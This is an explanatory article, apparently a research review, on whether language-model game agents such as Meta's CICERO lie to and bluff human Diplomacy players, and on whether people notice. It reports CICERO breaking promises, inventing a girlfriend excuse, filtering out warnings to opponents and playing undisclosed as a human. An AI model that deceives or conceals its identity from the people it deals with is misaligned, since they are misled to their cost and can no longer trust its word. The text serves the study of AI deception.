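# Bluffing and deception by language-model agents toward human players, and whether people notice

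## What counts as a lie or a bluff in a game, and what does noticing it mean?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose messages and moves in a game or negotiation, often with help from planning software. In 2022 Meta tested one such agent, CICERO, against human players of the strategy game Diplomacy. Researchers have since had other agents haggle with people over prices, answer their questions in interrogation games, and play party games in which some players hide their role. In most of these settings, one side does better if the other believes something false, and the agents do sometimes send false messages.

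Research on the subject measures how often an agent deceives and how often the human player notices, which are easy to confuse. An agent might mislead in every second message and get caught each time, or mislead once a game and never get caught. Many studies measure only one of these, and both measures depend on what the researchers decided to count as deception or noticing.

### Lies, bluffs and misleading truths

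The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, and even if it turns out to be true. For example, a seller who invents a rival offer of 60 has lied even if a real offer of 60 is sitting unread in their inbox.

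For a program, the closest equivalent to believing a statement is false is that the statement contradicts what the program itself represents as true. If an agent's instructions set its lowest price at 40 and it writes "I can't go below 70", it is lying in this sense. It is also bluffing, which means giving a false or exaggerated signal about one's own strength, limits or intentions to change the other side's choice. A bluff can also be wordless, as when a seller starts packing up the goods with no intention of leaving.

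A seller who says "I'll hold it for you until Friday" and sells to someone else on Thursday has broken a promise. Whether the seller also lied depends on what they planned when they made it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, counts a commitment as honest only if the speaker means it at the time and later keeps it. Telling a change of mind from a false promise requires some record of the earlier plan, which people rarely leave but a program's logs sometimes contain.

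People can also mislead without saying anything false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, give the example of a recruiter negotiating a job offer with Claire, the only suitable candidate they have found. The recruiter could lie and tell her that three other people would do just as well. If Claire remarks that there must be many good candidates, the recruiter could stay silent and let her go on thinking so, which is deception by omission. Or the recruiter could truthfully say that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest came to interview, which would leave Claire with the same false impression. This is paltering, the active use of true statements to mislead.

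In their experiments with human negotiators, those who paltered did about as well as those who lied. Those who paltered found their conduct easier to justify than lying, but the people they misled judged the two almost equally harshly after learning the truth. Neither a palter nor an omission is a lie on the traditional definition, so a researcher who checks each of an agent's sentences against the facts will miss both. A low count of lies is therefore weak evidence that an agent is honest.

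Lies are also harder to define in games because the players may expect to be misled. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that a lie requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of the statement. On his account, "that is the highest I can go" is not a lie between two hardened negotiators who both know that everyone misstates their limits, because neither is vouching for what they say. The encyclopedia's objection is that a notorious liar could then never lie to people who already distrust him, a result that Carson himself calls unacceptable when it follows from a rival definition. It is simpler to keep calling the statement a lie and to record separately whether it was licensed deception, meaning deception that the rules of the game or the experimenter's instructions allowed.

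### What a believed bluff is worth

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 90. These are their reservation values, the worst deal each would still accept. A reservation value usually reflects the negotiator's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Here, the seller won't go below 40 because another dealer would pay that much. Any price between 40 and 90 leaves both sides better off, and a price of 65 splits the gain evenly, 25 each.

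Now the seller claims a minimum of 70, and the buyer believes it. The buyer sees a range of 70 to 90, with a midpoint of 80. At that price the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 10, but the buyer thinks they split the difference. Each unit the seller adds to the false minimum raises the price by half a unit, until the claim passes 90. If the seller claims 95, the buyer sees no possible deal and leaves, and each side loses the 25 it could have gained.

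Suppose the seller does not know whether the buyer's limit is 90 or 60. An honest seller who splits the difference gains 25 from the first kind of buyer and 10 from the second. A seller who claims 70 gains 40 from the first and nothing from the second. If *p* is the chance that the buyer's limit is 90, the bluff earns 40*p* on average and honesty earns 10 + 15*p*, so the bluff earns more when *p* is above 0.4. At even odds, bluffing raises the seller's average from 17.5 to 20 and lowers the buyer's from 17.5 to 5. The seller gains much less than the buyer loses because half the deals no longer happen. Rogers and colleagues report the same pattern for paltering between people, which tends to win the negotiator a larger share but makes a failed negotiation more likely.

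A buyer who doesn't believe the seller's claim of 70 can hold out for 65, and the seller then gains nothing from the lie. Negotiators can also lie about things other than their limits. In the fixed-pie lie, a negotiator pretends to have the same priorities as the other side, so that an unequal deal looks like an even split.

### Can a language model intend to deceive?

The traditional definition of lying requires a belief and an intention, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either. Dung and Thormann (2026) call those who explain the models' behaviour by appeal to mental states "inflationists". Park and colleagues are sympathetic to the inflationists and draw on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a goal because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. If the best explanation of when a program tells the truth and when it does not is that it is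 trying to win, that is some evidence that it has that goal.

Some critics of this view describe the models as playing roles set by a prompt, while others call them "stochastic parrots" that string words together without meaning anything by them. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth. They distinguish a "hard" kind, which involves an attempt to deceive, from a "soft" kind, which does not. *AI assertion* raises the different obstacle that a speaker can assert something only if the people it deals with can sanction it. Under definitions that make every lie an assertion, a program that nobody can hold to account could not lie.

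Experiments can help resolve part of this dispute. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adapt a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff, however, depends on how the player thinks the opponent will interpret it. Researchers can distinguish the last two cases by changing what the target believes and checking whether the deceiver's behaviour changes. An agent that still claims a minimum of 70 after learning that the buyer has seen its real limit looks more like the dog. Smith and colleagues doubt that most existing examples show which kind of deception is involved, partly because researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional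 role, and it is unclear whether playing that role counts as trying to deceive anyone.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports the sceptical case with an example in which one coin toss decides whether a system trades on inside information and another decides whether it admits to having done so. A quarter of the time, the system trades and then denies it, which looks like a cover-up even though chance produced the denial, regardless of its effect on the listener. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that do not. In the price example, an agent that merely garbled its numbers would understate its minimum about as often as it overstated it, and understating it would lose the agent money. If nearly all the errors were overstatements, the advantage would probably be part of the explanation.

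Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of models with public parameters gave mixed results. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism an observer would assume. In other tests, what the recipient knew did affect how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer. The experiments did not test whether people notice deception. They also give a reason not to rely on questioning an agent afterwards. A model that agrees to pick a secret number and replies only "DONE" may not settle on a number until someone asks for it. Similarly, an agent that says it was bluffing may have come up with that explanation only when questioned.

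Most studies of games avoid the question of intention by defining deception through behaviour. The usual definition, from Park and colleagues, is the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes occasional mistakes. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) follows this approach, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) turns a similar idea into a test that researchers can score. An output is deceptive if it contradicts what the model's training or prompt gives as true, and if a trusting, rational listener who acted on it would advance the model's instructed goal. Bargaining suits this test well because the agent's true minimum is written in its prompt.

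*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) rejects the shortcut and requires evidence of deceptive intention as well as deceptive behaviour. Behavioural measures also differ in how closely they match human judgements of deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes one, belief misalignment, that tracked those judgements more closely than four earlier metrics did. The behavioural definition is enough for the buyer in the price example, since the price is 80 whatever went on inside the program. It is less useful for predicting how the same agent will behave in a different game, and Shkolnikov is right that it cannot explain why the agent chose the false statement.

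### How researchers measure noticing

Suppose a player reads messages and marks each one as honest or as a lie. The hit rate is the share of actual lies that the player flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the player flags. Overall accuracy is the share of all messages that the player judges correctly. Studies quote overall accuracy most readily, but it can be badly misleading when lies are rare.

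Suppose two players each read 100 messages. The trusting player never flags a message as a lie. The alert player flags 60% of the lies (the hit rate) and 20% of the honest messages (the false-alarm rate).

| | 10 lies in 100 messages | 50 lies in 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting player: accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Alert player: accuracy | 78% | 70% |
| Alert player: share of flags that are right | 25% | 75% |

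When ten of the 100 messages are lies, the player who catches none of them is more accurate than the alert player. The alert player catches six lies but also flags 18 of the 90 honest messages, so three in four of their accusations are wrong. The alert player is equally skilled in both columns, which differ only in the number of lies.

A hit rate alone can also mislead, since a player who calls everything a lie scores 100%. It has to be read together with the false-alarm rate, which is how often the player calls a truth a lie. A statistic called *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates. It measures how far apart lies and truths seem to the player, in standard deviations, separately from how suspicious the player is in general. A *d*′ of zero means that the player cannot tell lies from truths. The alert player's *d*′ is about 1.1.

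### How well people detect lies told by people

Real people do much worse than the alert player. The standard reference, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who assessed strangers without lie-detecting equipment or training. On average they classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47.55% of the lies and 61.34% of the truths, so their false-alarm rate, the share of truths they called lies, was about 39%. The mean *d*′ was 0.24. Police officers, court judges and others with professional experience of liars were no better than other people at judging the same statements.

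Two of the comparisons apply to games that people play by text. Judges who read transcripts were about as accurate as judges who could hear or see and hear the speaker, so the lack of a face or voice is probably not much of a handicap. People who talked with the speaker themselves, as a player in a negotiation does, were more inclined to believe what they heard than people who only watched.

The judges also called about 56% of statements true. This is truth bias, the tendency to believe what one is told more often than the facts warrant. Because of this bias, the 54% accuracy depends on half the statements being lies, as is usual in these experiments. Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy would be roughly 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. Being more suspicious does not help much, because it makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths,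 and the two effects roughly cancel (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*).

The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks that even 54% overstates how well people detect lies. *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, his explanation of the theory for general readers, says that the possibility of a lie does not occur to people unless something triggers suspicion. They do not weigh each statement and then lean towards belief. Levine chose "default" over "bias" because the habit is useful, since most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work otherwise. An experimenter who asks "was that a lie?" triggers suspicion, and Levine argues that without such a trigger people catch close to none of the lies they hear.

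Games differ in how much warning they give players to expect lies. Players of Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, know from the rules that somebody at the table is lying. A person haggling over a price has less warning. Players will probably notice more lies if a study asks them to rate every message. Levine is more hopeful about people who can check what they hear. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching for shifty behaviour. They do better when they can compare a statement with known facts, ask what the speaker stands to gain, or look for evidence. Some games allow such checks, because players can compare a promise about the next move with the move itself.

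Levine's favourite example of the default is a lie about identity. Psychologists often plant an assistant among their volunteers to pose as another volunteer, and the real volunteers almost never suspect it. Language-model agents create the same situation whenever players are not told that one of them is a program. CICERO once went further and explained an outage by telling another player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But noticing that a partner is a machine is different from noticing that the partner is lying. A buyer may know from the first message that the seller is a program and still believe that its minimum is 70, while another buyer may take the program for a person and disbelieve the figure at once. Asking players afterwards whether they faced a human or a bot measures only whether they recognised the machine.

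## Did CICERO lie to the people it played against?

Meta's developers built CICERO so that its messages would match its plans, and they said afterwards that it never set out to betray anyone. The following year, Park and colleagues reviewed records of its games and called it an expert liar. Much of the disagreement depends on how CICERO chose its moves and messages.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs one of the great powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and anyone who controls a majority wins outright. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once.

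An attack against a defender of equal strength fails, so players need help from each other. One player's unit can support another player's attack, and much of the players' talk is about who will support whom. None of these agreements is binding, and Meta AI tells newcomers that players can misrepresent their plans. Lying about one's orders is therefore licensed deception, but it can still be a bad idea because the victim usually stays in the game and remembers the lie.

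### How CICERO chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). A planning module chooses the moves, and a language model writes the messages. The planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each other player will do. It then searches for the moves that will give CICERO the best final score, with a small penalty for moves that a human player would be unlikely to make.

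That penalty is the main thing holding CICERO to its word at the moment it chooses its orders. For each possible set of orders *a*, the planner calculates

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

and picks the set with the highest total. Here *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected share of the final score, and τ(*a*) is the estimated probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations. If people usually do what they have just said they will do, τ favours keeping promises. The number λ sets how much this counts, and Meta set it at 0.003.

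Suppose a human who had made a certain promise would be 20 times as likely to keep it as to break it. Keeping it then adds 0.003 × ln 20, or about 0.009, to the total. CICERO would break the promise if that raised its expected score by more than 0.9 percentage points, in a game where the average player scores about 14%. Bakhtin and colleagues used larger values of λ when predicting the other players, so CICERO predicted that they would act more in line with their conversations than it did itself.

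The planner then gives the language model what the developers call an "intent", a set of moves for CICERO and for the person it is writing to. CICERO's moves are the orders it currently plans to give that turn. For the recipient, the planner picks the plausible move that is best for CICERO. If CICERO is playing Italy and plans to take Bulgaria with Austria's help, the language model might ask Austria to support the move.

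To train the language model to follow intents, Meta needed messages labeled with their senders' plans. It had nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games on webDiplomacy.net, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. Pairing each message with the moves its sender went on to make would have taught the model to write "I'll stay put" when the plan was to attack, because some senders had been lying.

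Meta trained a second model to infer players' intended moves from their conversations. It trained this model only on turns in which players seemed truthful, leaving out the 5% most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The second model then labelled the messages with intents. A human player's false promise to stay put could remain in the training data, but it would ideally get the label "stay put", as if it were honest. The language model would then learn to make that promise when the plan was to stay put.

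This worked fairly well. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. Meta also added a filter that stopped 65% of messages contradicting the plan in a test. In five games played by an earlier version of CICERO, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. If those rates held, a few dozen of the 5,277 messages CICERO later sent in its main test would have been false when it sent them.

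The errors may also have been more common when CICERO was planning an attack, which is when they mattered most. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely announce a hostile move honestly, so the language model had few good examples to follow in those cases.

### How a true promise gets broken

CICERO recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. A promise can therefore match the plan when CICERO sends it but be false by the time the orders take effect.

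Suppose CICERO is playing France and expects a final score of 20% if it stays out of the English Channel and 19% if it moves in. It tells England that it will stay out, which is its plan at the time. Germany then offers to help against England, and the planner now expects a score of 23% from moving in. Staying out is still worth only 20%, plus the 0.9 points for acting as a human probably would, so CICERO moves in. England relied on a message that was accurate when it arrived, and no rule required CICERO to send a correction.

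Bakhtin and colleagues show the planner doing something similar after CICERO, playing France, offers to end its fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO withdraws its fleet. But if England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts that England will attack and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh. Most people would call that a reasonable change of plan, since England had turned down the offer.

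CICERO's promises about later turns were less closely tied to its planning than its promises about the current turn. The planner chose CICERO's moves for the current turn only, and a model that imitated human players filled in the rest of the intent. A promise such as "I'll help you against Russia next year" might therefore reflect what a person in that position would plan rather than anything CICERO had decided. The planner also did not consider how a conversation would affect CICERO's relationship with the other player over the rest of the game. A human tempted to break a promise might worry about revenge three turns later, but CICERO did not explicitly calculate that risk.

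### The games on webDiplomacy.net

Meta entered CICERO in an online league for a fast version of Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It played 40 games against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

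These results show that CICERO could win, but they don't measure how often it lied. The setting was also unusual. One opponent, who outscored CICERO in two of three games and posted on Reddit as Specialist-Regret241, described the format as very new and niche and thought the players varied widely in skill.

The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players. Nobody told CICERO's opponents that they were facing a program in these games, and players could not see each other's usernames. The developers worried that people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. After the experiment ended, Meta told all the players that CICERO was a program.

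According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message sent during the games suggested that a player thought they were talking to an AI. One player said in a post-game chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The developers think CICERO's mistakes escaped notice because players were short of time and people sometimes make similar mistakes. Anyone who was suspicious but kept quiet would not appear in this evidence. It also concerns only whether players recognised CICERO as an AI, not whether they noticed it misleading them.

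### What the developers said about CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said it was designed to "never intentionally backstab" and that its messages matched its current plans, although "sometimes it changes its mind". In a question session on Reddit that December, a team member using the account MetaAI_Official agreed that CICERO did not always do what it had discussed but said it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that it only "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them.

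The developers had a practical reason to prefer honesty. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an analysis written the month after Meta announced CICERO, quotes the developer Adam Lerer as saying the team abandoned deception because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt its ability to cooperate later. Goff also thought CICERO got better results by being honest and working with its allies over the long term. The magazine Screenshot reported that early versions had been outright deceptive.

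Some press coverage claimed more than the developers did. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reported that the developers had removed CICERO's ability to lie. CICERO's design made lies less likely, but a language model that sometimes contradicts its instructions can still write a false promise. Peter Park later took the opposite view to Vice's, saying that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception" (quoted in Live Science's *'Master of deception'*).

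The developers made their statements in late 2022, before Park and colleagues published their examples, so the statements were not responses to those examples. The examples differ a good deal in what they show.

### The promise to England

In the most serious example, CICERO was playing France. According to Park and colleagues, it decided with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection against any attack there. Once England had accepted the promise, CICERO told Germany that the invasion could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because CICERO planned the betrayal with Germany before making its offer to England.

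The order of the conversations is suspicious, but it doesn't rule out a change of plan. CICERO recalculated after every message, so it could have planned to attack, switched to defending England when it wrote to England, and then switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later commentary on the dispute, considers this possibility. It describes CICERO's first message as a question to Germany about which of them should advance, which sounds less like a settled plan than Park and colleagues' version. It accepts that every message could have matched CICERO's plan at the time, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because what matters is whether the messages and moves together misled another player to their disadvantage.

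A simpler explanation is that CICERO may have been planning to help Germany all along, and the language model may have written a promise that contradicted the plan and got past the filter. That contradiction would make the promise a lie, though it could still have been an error that happened to be useful.

The most damaging detail is that CICERO later told Germany that England thought it had France's support. By then, at least, CICERO's messages reflected England's false belief and encouraged Germany to take advantage of it. But that belief could have been left over from an earlier, sincere offer. The transcripts show what CICERO wrote, but Park and colleagues do not cite the plan it held when it wrote to England. If it planned to support England, the promise was sincere and CICERO broke it later, but if it planned to help Germany attack, the promise was false from the start. This exchange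 is the best candidate for a planned lie among their examples, but they have not proved that it was one.

### Two broken agreements

Park and colleagues also describe CICERO, again playing France, agreeing with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area both would keep their units out of. CICERO then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. In this case the promise came before the proposal to attack, which is consistent with a change of plan. A demilitarised zone is also meant to last for several turns, but CICERO's planner only chose moves for the current one. The agreement may have been a phrase that human players tend to use in such positions, with no lasting plan behind it, but England would have been wrong to rely on it in either case.

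In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray it. Park and colleagues describe this as CICERO explaining its deception. The exchange shows that CICERO broke its commitment, but not that it was planning to attack when it made the agreement.

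The explanation isn't good evidence of CICERO's reasons either. The planner did predict what other players would do, so a predicted attack could have been the real cause. However, the language model received the planned moves but not the reasoning behind them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their control over how CICERO explained its actions. The language model may have just written what a person would say after betraying an ally.

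### The imaginary girlfriend

After the computers running CICERO failed for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of the developers, made the exchange public. Park and colleagues call the claim a bald-faced lie and suggest it may have helped CICERO by making the other player more confident that they were dealing with a person.

The statement was false, since CICERO had no girlfriend. But the planner handled only moves on the board and had no information about why CICERO had been away. The language model had learned from millions of messages between people, who do explain absences this way. The developers knew that it tended to invent details about its personal life, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce the problem, but this message got through. The message is better described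 as invented small talk than as a planned lie, because nothing suggests that CICERO chose the excuse for its effect on the listener.

The player was still misled, and Meta bears some of the responsibility because it trained CICERO on human conversation and entered it in games without telling the other players that it was an AI. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* lists casual chit-chat among CICERO's abilities. The rules of Diplomacy let players lie about their orders, but they are a weaker excuse for a false story about who is playing.

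### Did CICERO learn to deceive?

Park and colleagues present CICERO as an example of learned deception, in which a system learns to deceive because doing so helps it achieve a goal. The game with England and Germany offers some support, since CICERO won it with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But one game can't show that the broken promises caused the win, and CICERO was a strong player anyway.

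CICERO's training makes it less likely that the program learned lying as a strategy. It improved its play through reinforcement learning, playing against copies of itself and adjusting towards moves that led to better scores. These games included no messages, because generating conversations would have taken too much computation, so a false promise could not earn a reward during that stage. CICERO did learn when an attack improves its score, including an attack on a player who doesn't expect it. Combined with a language model that makes friendly promises, that is enough to produce betrayals.

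*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued similarly that honesty is a property of a whole system, so parts that are each honest can together produce deceptive behaviour. A player who keeps finding good reasons to break promises is dangerous to trust, even if each promise was sincere when it was made.

How dangerous CICERO's deception was depends partly on how often it happened, which can't be judged from a handful of examples. Park and colleagues say they found many cases, but they give no rate, and both of their examples involving England come from the same game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which labelled lies message by message, found CICERO less deceptive than human players. Jonathan May, one of the researchers behind that work, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO's messages are things Diplomacy players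 have said before and don't reflect what it is actually doing. If he is right, some of the promises it broke never reflected its plans.

### What CICERO left unsaid

The developers designed CICERO to keep some of its plans private. Because it based its messages on its real plans, it could tell an opponent which territory it was about to attack, so they added another filter to prevent this. For each message it checked, the filter predicted how the recipient would respond and estimated how well CICERO's planned moves would then work out. In the roughly 15% of cases where the choice of message mattered most, it threw out the three worst of eight candidates. The developers compared this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not announce it.

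Keeping a plan secret is an ordinary part of the game and need not involve deception, but this filter selected messages by their likely effect on what the other player would do. Given one true message that warned England and another about something else, it would tend to discard the warning. It could also have favoured false messages that helped CICERO, if the contradiction filter had missed them. The story about the girlfriend did not depend on the listener's likely reaction in this way.

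Staying silent about a change of plan is harder to defend after a promise. *We need to talk about Cicero* gives the example of two people who agree to share a flat before one of them gets a job in another town. Most people would forgive the change of plan if that person told the other immediately. Saying nothing for weeks while the other turns down other flats is much worse, even though the original agreement was sincere. On this view, Park and colleagues are too strict when they require an honest commitment to be kept whatever happens, while Meta is too lenient when it treats a change of mind as a full excuse. CICERO could change its plan and keep chatting to the person it was about to attack. The filter was designed to remove messages such as a warning, which would have given that person time to defend themselves.

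## Did Diplomacy players notice when CICERO misled them?

Nobody asked CICERO's opponents in Meta's webDiplomacy.net games which messages they believed, so those games don't show whether players noticed its lies. University researchers later ran 24 new games in which people labelled every message as they played. Their paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, reports that players suspected CICERO of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, even though CICERO broke fewer promises per message. The study has no full record of which of CICERO's messages were lies, so the number that players caught is unknown.

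Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Games lasted about three hours, with ten minutes per turn. Unlike Meta, the researchers told everyone in advance that a computer would be playing, and they asked players to guess which opponents were human.

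Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they were planning. They then marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. A lie could include hedging, broken commitments or anything else that felt deceptive.

These labels measured both lying and noticing in messages between people, but only the recipient's suspicion in messages from CICERO to a person.

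### How the researchers counted broken promises

To compare CICERO's honesty with people's, the researchers counted broken commitments. A program translated each message into abstract meaning representation, a structured format that records who says they will do what. It then compared the promised moves with the orders the sender gave at the end of the turn. If Germany agreed to move a fleet to Sweden but its final orders sent it elsewhere, the program counted a broken commitment, whatever the reason.

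The program made many mistakes. In one game, Turkey wanted Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to if its unit was forced out. The program classified this as a promise to move to Serbia and wrongly recorded a broken commitment. It also missed promises that named no particular move, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 they considered deceptive. The program had flagged 20 of them, a recall (hit rate) of 0.71. It had also flagged 19 messages the experts considered honest, so its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.51.

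| | CICERO to people | People to people | People to CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 | 5,119 |
| Broken commitments detected | 53 (0.76%) | 35 (1.5%) | 63 (1.2%) |
| Messages the recipient called a lie | 1,005 (14.4%) | 162 (7.1%) | not recorded |
| Messages the sender called a lie | not recorded | 45 (2.0%) | 273 (5.3%) |

CICERO broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to each other. The program's errors probably don't explain the difference. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the honest messages that the experts checked. If it did so equally often for CICERO and people, the true rates would be roughly 0.5% for CICERO and 1.6% for people, so CICERO's rate would be about a third of people's.

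However, CICERO also sent about 205 messages per game from each seat, while people sent about 107. Counting all recipients, and before any correction for errors, each copy of CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4. Someone choosing an ally for the whole game might care more about the number of broken commitments per game than about the rate per message.

The count also leaves out most kinds of lie. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 842 lies that people had told in earlier Diplomacy games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. Others involved feigned loyalty, false excuses or withheld information. CICERO's promises about later turns were only loosely connected to its planning, so a program that checks the current turn's orders could miss many of the false impressions CICERO created.

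### Why players distrusted CICERO

Players filled in a survey after the games, and most questions got 42 responses. About 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players. Just over half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs.

Players knew a machine was in the game and may have been prejudiced against it. They may also have mistaken confusion for dishonesty. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that if you follow what CICERO says over a whole game, "it's garbage", and a player who receives two contradictory messages could reasonably call one of them a lie. Or the players may have correctly identified deception that the program couldn't detect. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

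The distrust may have made CICERO less persuasive. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move beforehand but then made it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO succeeded in 10.9%. Worse suggestions from CICERO could also explain the difference, so it doesn't measure trust alone.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Copies that could exchange information about moves finished with about 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random old messages, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. CICERO chose moves well enough that it probably didn't need people to believe much of what it said.

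### Did players know which opponents were CICERO?

The researchers measured how well players identified the bots with an F-score, which combines the share of bots that a player identified with the share of the player's accusations that were right. Out of a perfect score of 1, the average was 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 by the end of the game. People playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that people can reliably identify CICERO.

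Those scores are less impressive than they look, because about four of each person's six opponents were CICERO. Suppose a player simply calls everyone a bot. That player finds every bot and is right two-thirds of the time, which gives an F-score of

2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80.

Tossing a coin for each opponent would score about 0.57, assuming the study scored players on finding CICERO, as its description implies. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that players learned to tell CICERO from people, or only that they became more willing to call anyone a bot. The share of humans they mistook for CICERO would help settle this, but the study doesn't report it.

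Returning players were better than newcomers at identifying the AIs. They may have been more skilled, or may just have known that most seats belonged to CICERO. In the survey, only 29% of players agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

### How many lies did people catch from each other?

Senders admitted to 45 lies in messages to other people, and the recipients caught five of them (11%). The recipients flagged 162 messages as lies in total, so only 3% of their accusations were right. The other 157 were false alarms, which made up 7.0% of the messages that senders had not called lies.

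Someone flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The players' *d*′, which measures how well they could tell lies from truths, was about 0.25. That is close to the average of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found in laboratory studies, but the match is partly luck, because the players caught so few lies that the figure could easily have been zero or twice as high.

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had already collected similar labels in 12 games with no bots. Their games could last a month, and the average player had played more than 50 games of Diplomacy before. The researchers paid a $10 bonus to whoever told the most lies that others believed. Senders marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies.

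In the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. The paper says that "humans spot 88.3% of lies", but that figure matches recipients' accuracy across all 2,475 messages, true and false. A player who believed every message would have scored 91.6% on the same measure.

Those figures imply that the recipients wrongly flagged about 125 honest messages.

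| | All-human games, two test games | 2024 games, people to people |
|---|---|---|
| Lies, as labelled by the sender | 207 of 2,475 (8.4%) | 45 of 2,276 (2.0%) |
| Hit rate | 20% | 11% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Share of accusations that were right | 25% | 3% |
| *d*′ | about 0.8 | about 0.25 |

The players in the all-human games were better at detecting lies, although they still missed four in five. They had much more time to think and to talk to other players. Peskov and colleagues found that they could catch lies that were easy to check with a third player, such as a denial of having said something. They tended to miss lies in promises of long-term alliance and in lengthy apologies.

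The share of correct accusations was lower in the 2024 games partly because lies were rarer there.

Software has also missed most lies in tests. The best program that Peskov and colleagues trained caught 38 of the 207 lies, slightly fewer than the players did. Wongkamjan and colleagues later used CICERO's estimates of each player's prospects to look for offers that were too good to be true. Their detector estimates how much the recipient would gain if the offer were honest, how much they would lose if it were a trick, and how much the sender would gain by tricking them. In a test with 80 lies from the same all-human games, it caught 19 and raised one false alarm. Its accusations were much more reliable than the players', but the researchers have not yet tested it with people during a game.

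### Why there is no hit rate for CICERO

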